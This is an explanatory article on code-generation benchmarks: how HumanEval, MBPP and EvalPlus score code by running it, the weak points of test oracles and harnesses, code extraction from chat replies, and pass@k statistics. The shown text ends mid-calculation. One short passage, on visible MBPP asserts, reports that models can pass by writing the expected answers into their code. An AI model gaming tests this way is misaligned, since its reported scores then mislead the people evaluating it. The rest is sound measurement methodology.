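# Code-generation benchmarks and structured output: what HumanEval, MBPP and EvalPlus measure

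## What it means to score code by running it

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems for measuring how well a language model writes programs. The best known, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks that a beginner should be able to solve. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a framework that generates many extra tests for existing benchmarks.

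HumanEval, MBPP and EvalPlus use execution-based scoring, in which a machine runs the model's program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Code suits this method because a machine can observe what a program does. Code is one kind of structured output, meaning model output that another program must be able to parse. Other kinds include database queries in SQL, data records in JSON and calls to external functions, and some of these cannot be run.

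### From tokens to a tested function

A language model writes code the same way it writes prose. It estimates how likely each possible token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) is to come next in the text so far. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the output ends. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can give a different program each time, and each output is called a sample. This basic loop does not run the program, though coding agents add that as a separate step.

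What the model has to write is usually a function, a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of how software tests reach their verdicts, use a handy example: a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is one if it divides by 4, except that century years must also divide by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. In Python:

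```python
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    """Return True if year is a leap year."""
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The top line is the signature, which sets the function's name, its input (a whole number) and the type of its result (`bool`, a true-or-false value). The text in triple quotes is the docstring, a description for human readers. `%` gives the remainder of division. In a HumanEval problem, the model receives the signature and docstring and must write the rest.

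Each problem also comes with unit tests and a reference solution, which is the benchmark's own answer. A unit test checks that a function returns the expected value for one given input. For example, `assert is_leap_year(2024) == True` raises an error if the two sides differ. Mughal and Bilal break a test into the input, the program, its output and the oracle, which is whatever decides if that output is right. In this example, the oracle is `True`, which somebody had to know and write down. An oracle can also be a second program, as in EvalPlus, which runs the reference solution on each new input and compares its output with that of the program being tested.

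Scoring can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts a wrong output, and a false fail rejects an acceptable one. Barr, Harman and colleagues define a formal term for avoiding each in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Let G(a) mean that a behaviour a is right, and D(a) that the oracle accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out false passes, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false fails. In general, no oracle can be both. Barr and colleagues call G the "ground truth", which is right by definition but can't be known outside trivial cases. Benchmark papers use the same phrase for the reference solution, which can be wrong, and Liu and colleagues found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

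False fails often come from vague tasks. The docstring above does not name a calendar. Europe still used the Julian calendar in 1500, in which that year was a leap year, so a function that returns `True` for 1500 is arguably correct, but a test that expects `False` will fail it. When Austin and colleagues reviewed part of MBPP by hand, they found more mundane causes, such as tests that required exact equality between decimal numbers, or a particular order in a list where order did not matter.

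### Four levels of being right

A structured output can be correct at four levels: it parses, it satisfies the types or the schema, it runs, and it does what the task asked. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and nesting that an output must have. Each line below could replace the last line of `is_leap_year` and would fail at a different level.

| Level | A line that fails there | What goes wrong |
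|---|---|---|
| Parses | `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0` | The bracket never closes, so Python cannot read the code |
| Satisfies the types | `return str(year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0))` | The logic is right, but the result is the text "True" or "False" where the signature promises a `bool` |
| Runs | `return is_leap_year(year - 400)` | The function calls itself without end until Python aborts it |
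| Does what the task asked | `return year % 4 == 0` | 1900 comes out as a leap year |

These levels are less strictly ordered than they seem. Python ignores type annotations when it runs code, so the version with `str` runs without an error, and finding the fault beforehand takes a separate type checker. A compiler for Java or Rust would reject the equivalent program. The fault still matters in Python, because any non-empty text counts as true, and code that used the result in an `if` statement would treat every year as a leap year.

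Other formats fit the same scheme with some adjustment. An SQL query has to parse, refer to tables and columns that exist, run, and return the rows the user wanted. A JSON record does not run, so once it parses and matches its schema, the only remaining check is whether its values are right.

The levels also differ in how much information the checker needs. A parser needs only the grammar of the language, a type checker also needs the signature, and detecting a crash requires only an input to run. Barr and colleagues call the detection of crashes and other obvious faults an implicit oracle, because it requires no description of the task. None of these checks can determine whether 1900 should give `True` or `False`. That information has to come from outside the program, which is why most of the difficulty in scoring code lies at the last level.

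Austin and colleagues sorted the failures on MBPP in much the same way, into syntax errors, type errors, other runtime errors and failed assertions. A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between these. A program must parse, run and return the expected values to pass. A wrong type counts against it only if it affects a result that a test checks.

### Why researchers stopped comparing text

When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021, most evaluations of code models compared the model's text with a reference solution, either by checking for an exact match or by measuring similarity. The usual similarity measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It scores a text from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for brevity.

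Programs defeat this kind of comparison easily. Here is another correct leap-year function, which looks up the number of days in February:

```python
from calendar import monthrange

def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    return monthrange(year, 2)[1] == 29
```

It agrees with the reference solution on every year of the calendar. But when the two `return` lines are split into words and symbols, they share only one adjacent pair, an opening bracket followed by `year`. Changing one symbol in the reference solution, so that it ends in `year % 400 != 0`, keeps nineteen of the twenty words and symbols in its `return` line but makes the function wrong for every century year. It then accepts 1900 and rejects 2000. Any measure of shared wording will score this broken version well above the correct one.

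Chen and colleagues checked whether this happens with real model output. They computed BLEU for HumanEval samples from a 12-billion-parameter Codex model, comparing each sample with its reference solution, and plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily and were "not cleanly separable", and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The published plots cover only four randomly chosen problems, which would be weak evidence on their own.

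Results on MBPP were similar. Austin and colleagues found little correlation between the average BLEU score of their largest model's samples on each task and the share of those samples that solved it. They point out that renaming a program's variables is enough to remove most of its textual overlap with the reference solution without changing what the program does.

The strongest evidence against scoring code by BLEU comes from a slightly older paper, *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced 10,000 Python problems at three levels of difficulty. Each generated program was compared with every human solution on file, and the highest BLEU score was kept. For GPT-Neo, an open model of the time, BLEU rose from 27.1 on the introductory problems to 29.3 on the competition problems, while the share it solved fell from 3.9% to zero. A version of GPT-2 less than a twentieth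 the size solved 1% of the introductory problems but beat GPT-Neo on BLEU at the two harder levels, so a team that chose between them by BLEU could have picked the weaker model.

Some researchers tried to improve on BLEU with CodeBLEU, which also compares the programs' syntax trees and how data flows through them. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) cites a study in which CodeBLEU tracked human opinion better than plain BLEU did, but CodeBLEU still measures resemblance to a particular answer. Text comparison doesn't require a safe environment for running untrusted code, which may help explain why it is still used. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists BLEU as one of two common metrics for generation tasks, but calls its validity for code debatable and warns that code can score highly without being executable.

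Headline scores, though, came to rely on running the code. Chen and colleagues argued that developers already judge code this way, since few organisations will merge a change that fails its tests, and some write the tests before the program. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes pass@k, a measure of how often samples pass their tests, as the de facto standard.

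### What a passed test suite proves

Suppose the tests for `is_leap_year` check that 2024 gives `True`, 2023 gives `False` and 2000 gives `True`. These tests include a century year, but the wrong version `return year % 4 == 0` still passes all three. Passing shows only that the function agrees with the oracle on those three inputs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a passed suite shows that no tested input triggered a bug, but leaves open whether the program meets its requirements on other inputs. Functional correctness means doing what the task asks on every valid input, and tests can check only a sample of those inputs.

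How good the sample is depends on the bug. In any 400 consecutive years, `year % 4 == 0` gives the wrong answer for exactly three, the century years that do not divide by 400. If a tester draws m years at random, the chance of missing the bug is

(1 − 3/400)^m

which comes to 93% for ten tests and 47% for a hundred. The single test `is_leap_year(1900) == False`, written by someone who had the exceptions in mind, catches it at once. So a count of tests says rather little about the strength of a suite.

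A computer can quickly test this function on every year from 1 to 9999 and establish whether it is correct for that range, provided the oracle is right. But most benchmark problems take lists or strings, which have far too many possible values to test them all.

Code can also pass its tests but lack qualities that matter to whoever has to use it. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* mention maintainability, readability, security and efficiency. For example, a leap-year function that counted up from year zero, one year at a time, would be needlessly slow but would still pass.

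One remedy is a formal verifier, a program that checks mathematically that code meets a stated condition for all inputs. Liu and colleagues call this the ideal, but they turned to more tests because a verifier for arbitrary problems seemed out of reach. A proof also covers only the condition that somebody stated. Suppose the condition for `is_leap_year` is that any year it reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. This is true of all leap years, but a verifier checking only this condition would accept two wrong implementations, `return year % 4 == 0` and `return False`.

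Vempaty and colleagues showed how wide this gap can be. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve HumanEval problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, using a method another group published in 2025. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition on the result, so the verifier mostly checked that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% tied the result to a function or predicate in a separate specification. The remaining 3.4% had some condition written directly into the code, which Vempaty and colleagues note can be meaningful. They also built a pipeline that rejects any program without a link to a specification. On a Rust version of MBPP, 11.48% of the programs that passed the whole pipeline, including its proof step, still failed hidden tests.

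## How a HumanEval or MBPP problem is written, prompted and run

Software called a harness connects a language model to a benchmark's tests. It builds a prompt from each problem, collects the model's text samples, turns each one into a program the tests can run, and records whether that program passes. Choices made in these steps can change a score by tens of points.

### One problem from prompt to verdict

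OpenAI stores each HumanEval problem as an identifier, a prompt, a reference solution, a set of tests and the name of the function to test. Chen and colleagues print problem 12, `longest`, in the Codex paper with eight samples from their 12-billion-parameter model. The function should return the longest string in a list, or the first of them if several tie. For an empty list, it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing".

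The prompt consists of an import line, the signature and a docstring. The docstring describes the task and gives three examples in the style of an interactive Python session, where `>>>` marks what a user types and the next line is the result. For example, `longest(['a', 'bb', 'ccc'])` gives `'ccc'`. The prompt ends with the docstring, and the text the model adds after it is the completion.

Chen and colleagues drew completions by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold (95% here). For the printed samples, they set the temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens get picked, to 0.8.

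Codex tended to write more functions or statements after the end of a function. Chen and colleagues therefore ended each sample as soon as one of five stop sequences appeared: a line break followed directly by `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. Python indents the body of a function, so any of these at the left margin means that the function is over.

This rule can cut off code that the function needs. One printed sample for a problem about counting palindromes calls `is_palindrome`, `is_odd` and `is_even`, which the program never defines, and the sample counts as wrong. Codex could not define these helpers further down the file, as a human programmer might, because the next `def` at the left margin would have ended the sample.

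OpenAI's test runner, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, then joins the prompt, the completion and the tests into one program and adds a line that calls the tests. For the first of the eight samples, the result looks like this (with the docstring shortened and comments added):

```python
# The prompt
from typing import List, Optional

def longest(strings: List[str]) -> Optional[str]:
    """ (description of the task)
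    >>> longest(['a', 'bb', 'ccc'])
    'ccc'
    """
# The completion
    return max(strings, key=len) if strings else None

# The tests
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([]) == None              # empty list
    assert candidate(['x', 'y', 'z']) == 'x'  # three-way tie
    # two strings of four letters, of which the first should win:
    assert candidate(['x', 'yyy', 'zzzz', 'www', 'kkkk', 'abc']) == 'zzzz'

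# The call
check(longest)
```

The runner joins these pieces exactly as they are, so if the completion loses its four leading spaces, `return` ends up outside the function and Python rejects the whole program. Without the last line, Python defines the tests but never runs them. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a study of language models as graders of code, describes an earlier scorer that had this fault and could record false passes.

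Running unread generated code is risky because, as Chen and colleagues point out, generated programs are often wrong and GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, contains malicious code. They ran the samples inside gVisor, a system that emulates the host machine's resources so that a program cannot reach the real ones directly, and they blocked network traffic that the experiment did not need. The public runner has much weaker protection. It works in a temporary folder, disables Python functions that delete files or start and kill processes, and is labelled in a code comment as not being a security sandbox. OpenAI's *human eval*, the official release of the harness, comes with the line that executes generated code switched off, so that users have to read a warning before they enable it.

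Each program also has a time limit, since an endless loop would otherwise hold up the evaluation. The runner records one of three results: "passed", "timed out" or "failed". Slow hardware can cause a correct program to fail, and OpenAI notes that a shortage of memory can do the same. In OpenAI's example, the harness tests 32,800 programs, 200 samples for each of the 164 problems, in about 16 minutes.

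A sample has to pass every assert. Three of the eight samples for `longest` did so. Chen and colleagues print only the overall verdicts, but working through the code shows which tests each sample would pass:

| Sample | What it returns | Empty list | `['x', 'y', 'z']` | Six strings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first of the longest strings | Pass | Pass | Pass | Correct |
| 2 | The last of the longest strings | Pass | Fail (`'z'`) | Fail (`'kkkk'`) | Wrong |
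| 4 | The last string in alphabetical order | Pass | Fail (`'z'`) | Pass | Wrong |
| 8 | The first of the longest strings, if there are any | Fail (crash) | Pass | Pass | Wrong |

Sample 8 is correct for every list except the empty one, but it scores zero, the same as a sample that does nothing. The runner stops at the first failed assert, so it does not record how many of the tests a program would pass. "Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" had also reported the average share of tests passed, because models solved so few APPS problems outright, but Chen and colleagues decided against such partial credit.

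Sample 4 ignores length, yet it passes the test with six strings because `'zzzz'` also happens to come last alphabetically. The three-way tie is the only test that catches the error.

### Why OpenAI wrote the problems by hand

OpenAI trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python code, collected in May 2020 from 54 million public GitHub repositories. GitHub already held solutions to many existing programming exercises. More than ten public repositories, for example, contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that supplied part of APPS. A model could have solved such problems by recalling an answer, so Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 HumanEval problems themselves.

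"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code," the 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval, concedes that writing the problems by hand did not guarantee novelty. Several are textbook exercises, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, computing Fibonacci numbers or checking whether a number is prime. For these exercises, only the wording and the tests were new.

The problems cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and Chen and colleagues compare some of them to easy job interview questions. Their difficulty for the models of the time varied widely. A single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 90% chance of solving `incr_list`, which adds 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance of solving a problem that sums the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a 0.5% chance of solving `decode_cyclic`. The `decode_cyclic` prompt contains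 a function that scrambles text by rotating each group of three characters, and the model has to write the reverse. The one-line reference solution applies the scrambling function twice more, since three rotations return each group to its original order.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports an average of 7.7 tests per HumanEval problem. The number varies a lot. `longest` has three asserts and `unique` has one, while the test for `add` includes a loop that tries 100 random pairs of numbers. The average also overstates how much is checked, because some asserts check little or nothing. Two of the ten asserts for `digitSum` are placeholders that just assert `True`. In `sort_third`, three of the seven asserts compare the function's output with the output of a second call to the same function, so they pass for almost any program that runs without crashing.

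### How Google collected MBPP

Austin and colleagues got the MBPP problems from an internal pool of crowd workers at Google who had basic knowledge of Python. For each problem, they asked a worker to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three asserts. The workers could look things up on the internet. They were told to make each problem statement concrete enough for a person to turn into code without asking questions, and to write functions that run on their own and print nothing.

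Most of MBPP's 974 problems are described in a single sentence. The median reference solution has five lines and the longest has 50. When Austin and colleagues labelled a random 100 of the problems by topic, 58 were mathematical, 43 involved processing lists and 19 involved processing text. Some problems had more than one label.

HumanEval is purely a test set, but MBPP also has problems for training. According to Google's notes on the dataset, which GitVerse hosts in copy, the task numbers determine the split:

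| Task numbers | Problems | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | Worked examples to put in the prompt |
| 11–510 | 500 | Testing |
| 511–600 | 90 | Validation during training |
| 601–974 | 374 | Fine-tuning (further training on this kind of task) |

Austin and colleagues then found that many descriptions did not follow the instructions. One problem asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying what kind of squares, and some functions took a list and its length as separate inputs. They checked, rewrote and pruned part of the collection by hand, leaving an edited set of 426 problems. They made sure that each of these had a conventional function signature, a description that a human would find unambiguous, and tests that matched the description.

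Hugging Face distributes both versions of MBPP, as "full" and "sanitized", each with its own four splits. An "MBPP score" can therefore refer to different sets of problems. For example, Austin and colleagues mostly reported results on the 500 test problems of the full version, while Fetanat used the 257 test problems of the sanitized one.

### Visible and hidden tests

The two benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the tests the model sees. In the original MBPP format, the prompt contains the task description followed by all three asserts, and the answer passes if it satisfies those same asserts. HumanEval prompts don't include the tests, although most docstrings contain a few examples.

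An MBPP prompt has to include something like an assert because MBPP's descriptions, unlike HumanEval's prompts, leave out the function signature. One problem asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array. Its tests call a function named `smallest_missing` with the array and the positions of its first and last elements. The description mentions neither the name nor the two positions, so without an assert, a model could write a correct function that the tests cannot call.

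Visible asserts also make it possible to pass by writing the expected answers into the code, though Austin and colleagues saw this only rarely. They varied the number of asserts in the prompt for their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed. The model solved 43.2% of the problems with only the function's name in the prompt and 55.2% with one assert. Going from one assert to three made little difference. Austin and colleagues write that the model solved only three more problems, though the 58.4% in their table would mean about 16 more out of 500. They conclude that the model mostly did not use the asserts to work out what the function should do. The jump from the first assert fits this reading, since one example is enough to show the number of inputs and the type of result.

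Some of HumanEval's hidden tests also repeat examples shown in the prompt. The only test for `unique` repeats its docstring example, as do eight of the thirteen asserts for `is_prime`. Other prompts, such as the one for `car_race_collision`, have no examples, and the one for `median` has a wrong example. It gives 15.0 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20. The hidden test checks for the correct answer, 8.0, so a model's solution has to contradict the example to pass.

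### How far the wording moves the score

Austin and colleagues measured the effect of clearer problems by comparing the original and edited versions of MBPP on 100 problems that appear in both. The largest model solved 63% of them in the original version and 79% in the edited one. Two smaller models, with 8 and 68 billion parameters, gained 10 and 13 percentage points.

The model was the same throughout, so flaws in the problems caused at least some of the failures on the original benchmark. Better descriptions don't explain all of the gain, because the editors changed the tests of 30 of the 100 problems as well as the text of 56. Chance also played a part, since the largest model solved 16 problems only in the edited set, and about two of those were identical in both sets.

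Austin and colleagues also examined 38 problems on which the two versions had led to different results. In 15 of them, only the description had changed. Most of those edits added a missing detail, such as that a nested list should be flattened before the function sums it. Others specified the form of the inputs or the result.

Austin and colleagues used few-shot prompting, putting three solved problems before each new one, and their model's score depended heavily on which three they chose. With the best set, the model solved about 60% of the test problems, and with many others it solved far fewer. With one of the weaker sets, though, it solved 19 problems that it missed with the best set. Failed samples often referred to a data structure from one of the solved problems.

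Chen and colleagues found a related effect on HumanEval, where Codex wrote worse code if the solved problems placed before the prompt contained subtle bugs. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Like the MBPP results, this finding comes from 2021 models that were not trained to follow instructions, so we can't infer from it how sensitive current models are.

### Chat models and the extraction of code

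The models of 2021 continued the text they were given, so their output could go more or less directly into the test runner. A chat model replies to a request instead. Given the prompt for `longest`, it typically writes an introductory sentence, then the complete function between two code fences (lines of three backticks that mark the beginning and end of code), and perhaps an explanation. The harness has to extract the code first, because if it appends the whole reply to the prompt, the result is not valid Python and the sample fails even if the function is correct.

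Failing to extract the code from a model's reply before running it can lower the model's score. Dream 7B, an open model that does not have to generate its tokens from left to right, sometimes put its HumanEval answers inside code fences. In *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025), its raw output scored around 8% below the figure that Dream's developers had published. Extracting the function from the reply reduced the gap to under 2%.

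Even with extraction in place, two harnesses can give the same model different scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored several published models under one fixed procedure. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the published figures was about two percentage points. But Dream 7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval instead of 57.9%, a gap that readers could easily mistake for a real difference between two models. A related model, Dream-Coder 7B, had a similar gap on MBPP. The paper attributes both gaps to the developers' own scripts, which generate or process the answers differently.

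There is no standard rule for extracting code from a reply. Fetanat's harness takes the last fenced block, which works well when there is only one but would pick the wrong one if a model added an example of how to call its function. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, uses the start and end markers of the original MBPP prompt if they are present. The pipeline in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) handles replies in several formats by trying one method after another. If a reply should be in JSON, the pipeline tries to parse it, then searches for the expected field, then attempts a repair, and finally treats the reply as plain text. It also records which method worked so that researchers can separate formatting errors from reasoning errors.

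Fetanat compared extraction rules on a damaged model that often added stray brackets to its code. The choice of block hardly mattered: 33.10% of answers were valid Python under the last-block rule, and 33.12% were when any valid block was accepted. Without extraction, the figure was 0.04%. The extraction method did matter in *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages. One simple method lowered Dolphin-Mixtral's result by only 0.75 percentage points compared with a better method, but it failed to extract code correctly from the output of four models without special training for coding. A harness using that method would therefore rank models partly by how they format their replies.

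Some format failures do come from the model. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) tested coding agents with simple and more elaborate instructions. Two capable models failed 26 times under the elaborate ones, and 25 of those failures were due to format, mainly because the models added explanations where the harness allowed only code. Whether this should count against them depends on the purpose of the test. The extra text will break a program that feeds the reply straight into another program, but it will not bother a person reading it in a chat window.

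Researchers can also leave such cases out. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), which repeated an earlier study with newer models, dropped 23 tasks because code could not be extracted from some replies, and kept 195. It recalculated the earlier results for the same 195 tasks to keep the comparison fair. Dropping tasks avoids false fails, but the score then covers fewer problems, chosen partly by how the models formatted their answers.

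The harness can also prevent the problem by writing the start of the model's reply itself. In Guidance's *Example* of generating and running code, it writes a short introduction, an opening code fence and the HumanEval prompt. The model continues from inside the code block, and the closing fence serves as a stop sequence. This restores the 2021 procedure, but it only works where the user can write the start of the reply.

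The largest of these recently measured effects came from leaving function names out of the prompt. Fetanat gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, the 257 sanitized MBPP problems without the function names that the tests expect, and collected 128 answers to each. At least one answer passed on 12.45% of the problems, compared with 79.38% in a separate run with the names added. The second run used new answers, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 67 points. Most of the failures in the first run were therefore false fails, since the model could solve the problems but the prompt didn't give the names its functions needed. The original MBPP format avoids this because its prompts include the asserts, which contain the names.

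A common way to check a harness is to run the reference solutions through it. Fetanat's test runner passed all 421 reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, and rejected programs written to exit early or fake a pass. But a reference solution already has the right function name and needs no extraction, so this check could not detect the fault in the prompts.

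## The pass@k score and its margin of error

Benchmarks usually combine the test results into a single score, pass@k, which is the estimated chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. For k = 1, this is the average share of samples that pass, but estimating it for larger k takes more care.

### Counting the draws that fail

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try. If the tries are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the value to estimate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, Chen and colleagues estimate this value by drawing n samples, where n is larger than k, and counting the c samples that pass. They then calculate the probability that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one pass. If they drew only k samples and recorded whether any passed, each problem would contribute only a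 yes or no, and the score would vary a lot from run to run.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures. The estimate for one problem is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10 samples, c = 3 correct samples and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 21 of those sets contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

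Putting the observed pass rate c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.832. This amounts to drawing five samples from the ten but putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can come up twice. This one example can't show the bias, since 0.832 would be exactly right if p were 0.3. Over many sets of ten samples from a model whose p is 0.3, the number that pass varies, and the shortcut averages 0.760 while the counting formula averages 0.832, the true value. The counting formula is right on average because any five of the ten samples are five independent tries, which all fail with chance 0.7^5, and averaging over every group of five leaves that chance unchanged.

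Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still has some error even when n is more than five times k. Because the error shrinks as n grows, a team using the shortcut could raise its score just by drawing more samples.

The counting formula has a practical problem of its own. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Most of the factors cancel, though, which leaves a product of c ordinary fractions:

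1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n)

In the example, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, as before. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, prints a short function for this, which in plain Python amounts to:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:      # too few failures to fill a draw of k
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
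        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
```

The formula works only if n is the number of independent samples for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set n to the number of test cases run on a single program. Those cases all test the same attempt, so they give no information about what a second attempt would do.

The n samples also can't show what would happen with more than n tries. If none of ten samples passes, p could be zero or it could be 1%, and at 1% at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly pass. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding more problems does not generally solve this. With n samples per problem, the data determine pass@k only up to k = n, and any figure beyond that usually depends on an assumed statistical model. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends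 drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k.

### What k changes

For the three HumanEval problems whose difficulty for Codex the previous section compared, the chance of at least one success grows like this, assuming independent tries:

| Problem | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers at even positions | 17% | 84.5% | Over 99.9% |
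| Reverse a scrambling function | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

At k = 1, most of the score comes from the easy problem. By k = 100, the first two problems no longer matter, and the score depends on whether the model can ever solve the third. So pass@1 is closer to measuring how often the model is right, while pass@100 is closer to measuring how many problems it can solve at all.

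Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Applying the average single-try success rate of 35.8% to every problem would predict 98.8% for ten tries, far above the correct 63.1%, because extra tries don't help on problems the model already solves and help little on those it almost never solves.

In 2021, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. (A table in the paper that reports these results gives 72.3% for the second figure.) If every problem had been equally hard, 100 tries at 28.8% each would have solved practically all of them. Nearly 30% remained unsolved, so Codex must have had a very low chance of solving many of the problems.

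A model can also improve at one value of k and hardly at all at another. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. On about 500 business tasks in five areas, pass@1 rose by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points, depending on the area. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

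### Why temperature has to match k

Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At a low temperature, the model produces near-copies of its most likely program, so if that program is wrong, the copies are wrong too. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, and pass@100 needs only one of them to work.

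In an invented benchmark with two problems, a model at a low temperature solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. At a high temperature, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The low temperature scores higher at k = 1, with 47.5% against 32.5%. At k = 100, it scores only 50%, while the high temperature scores 99.7%.

A paper's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different settings of the same model, and no single setting would necessarily achieve both. Low temperatures aren't always best for single attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require fixing a reported problem in a real software project. With a simple agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks per attempt at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature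 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0 and 0.2.

### Who picks the passing sample?

For k above 1, pass@k assumes somebody can pick out the sample that works. On a benchmark, the hidden tests do this. A programmer using an autocomplete tool usually has no such tests and doesn't want to read 100 suggestions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one random sample per problem, and 77.5% when they used the hidden tests to choose among 100 samples. They also tried choosing without the tests, by taking the sample with the highest mean log-probability, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in the program. This solved 44.5%, a gain over random choice about a sixth as large as the gain from using the tests.

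Choosing the sample with the highest total log-probability, rather than the highest mean, could do slightly worse than choosing at random, perhaps because each extra token lowers the total, which favours short programs. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings from code, and picked the sample from which it was most likely to reproduce the original docstring. This did better than choosing at random but worse than choosing by mean log-probability.

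Even a few tests help much more. APPS problems come with three worked examples, which Chen and colleagues used to filter 1,000 Codex samples per problem. On the introductory problems, a sample picked from those that passed the filter was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% without the filter. At least one of the 1,000 samples passed the full tests on 25.0% of these problems, so no way of choosing among the samples could have scored higher. A high pass@k is therefore useful to someone who can easily check outputs, even if the check is incomplete, while pass@1 is a better guide for everyone else.

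### When every sample has to pass

Some users need the opposite of pass@k. If a program requests the same kind of output every night and acts on it with nobody watching, what matters is whether the output is right every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents that use software tools, introduced a score for this, written pass^k: the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The estimate comes from the same kind of counting, now of the draws that contain only passes:

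C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose nine out of ten samples pass. Any five of the ten must include a pass, since there is only one failure, so pass@5 is 1. But the chance that all five pass is 126/252, or 0.5, because a random group of five includes the failure half the time. Raising the pass rate to the fifth power gives 0.59. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this shortcut is too high on average, whereas the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is too low.

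The two scores can differ widely for real systems. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, run with another agent program, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times.

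The right score for an unattended program depends on which errors the program can detect. If the output does not parse, the program can detect this and retry, so its success rate for such errors is closer to pass@k. A well-formed output with a wrong value triggers no retry, so the all-pass score is the relevant one for that kind of error.

### How far to trust a single score

One HumanEval problem is worth 1/164 of the total, or 0.61 percentage points. A model that scores 90% has a standard error of

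√(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) ≈ 0.023

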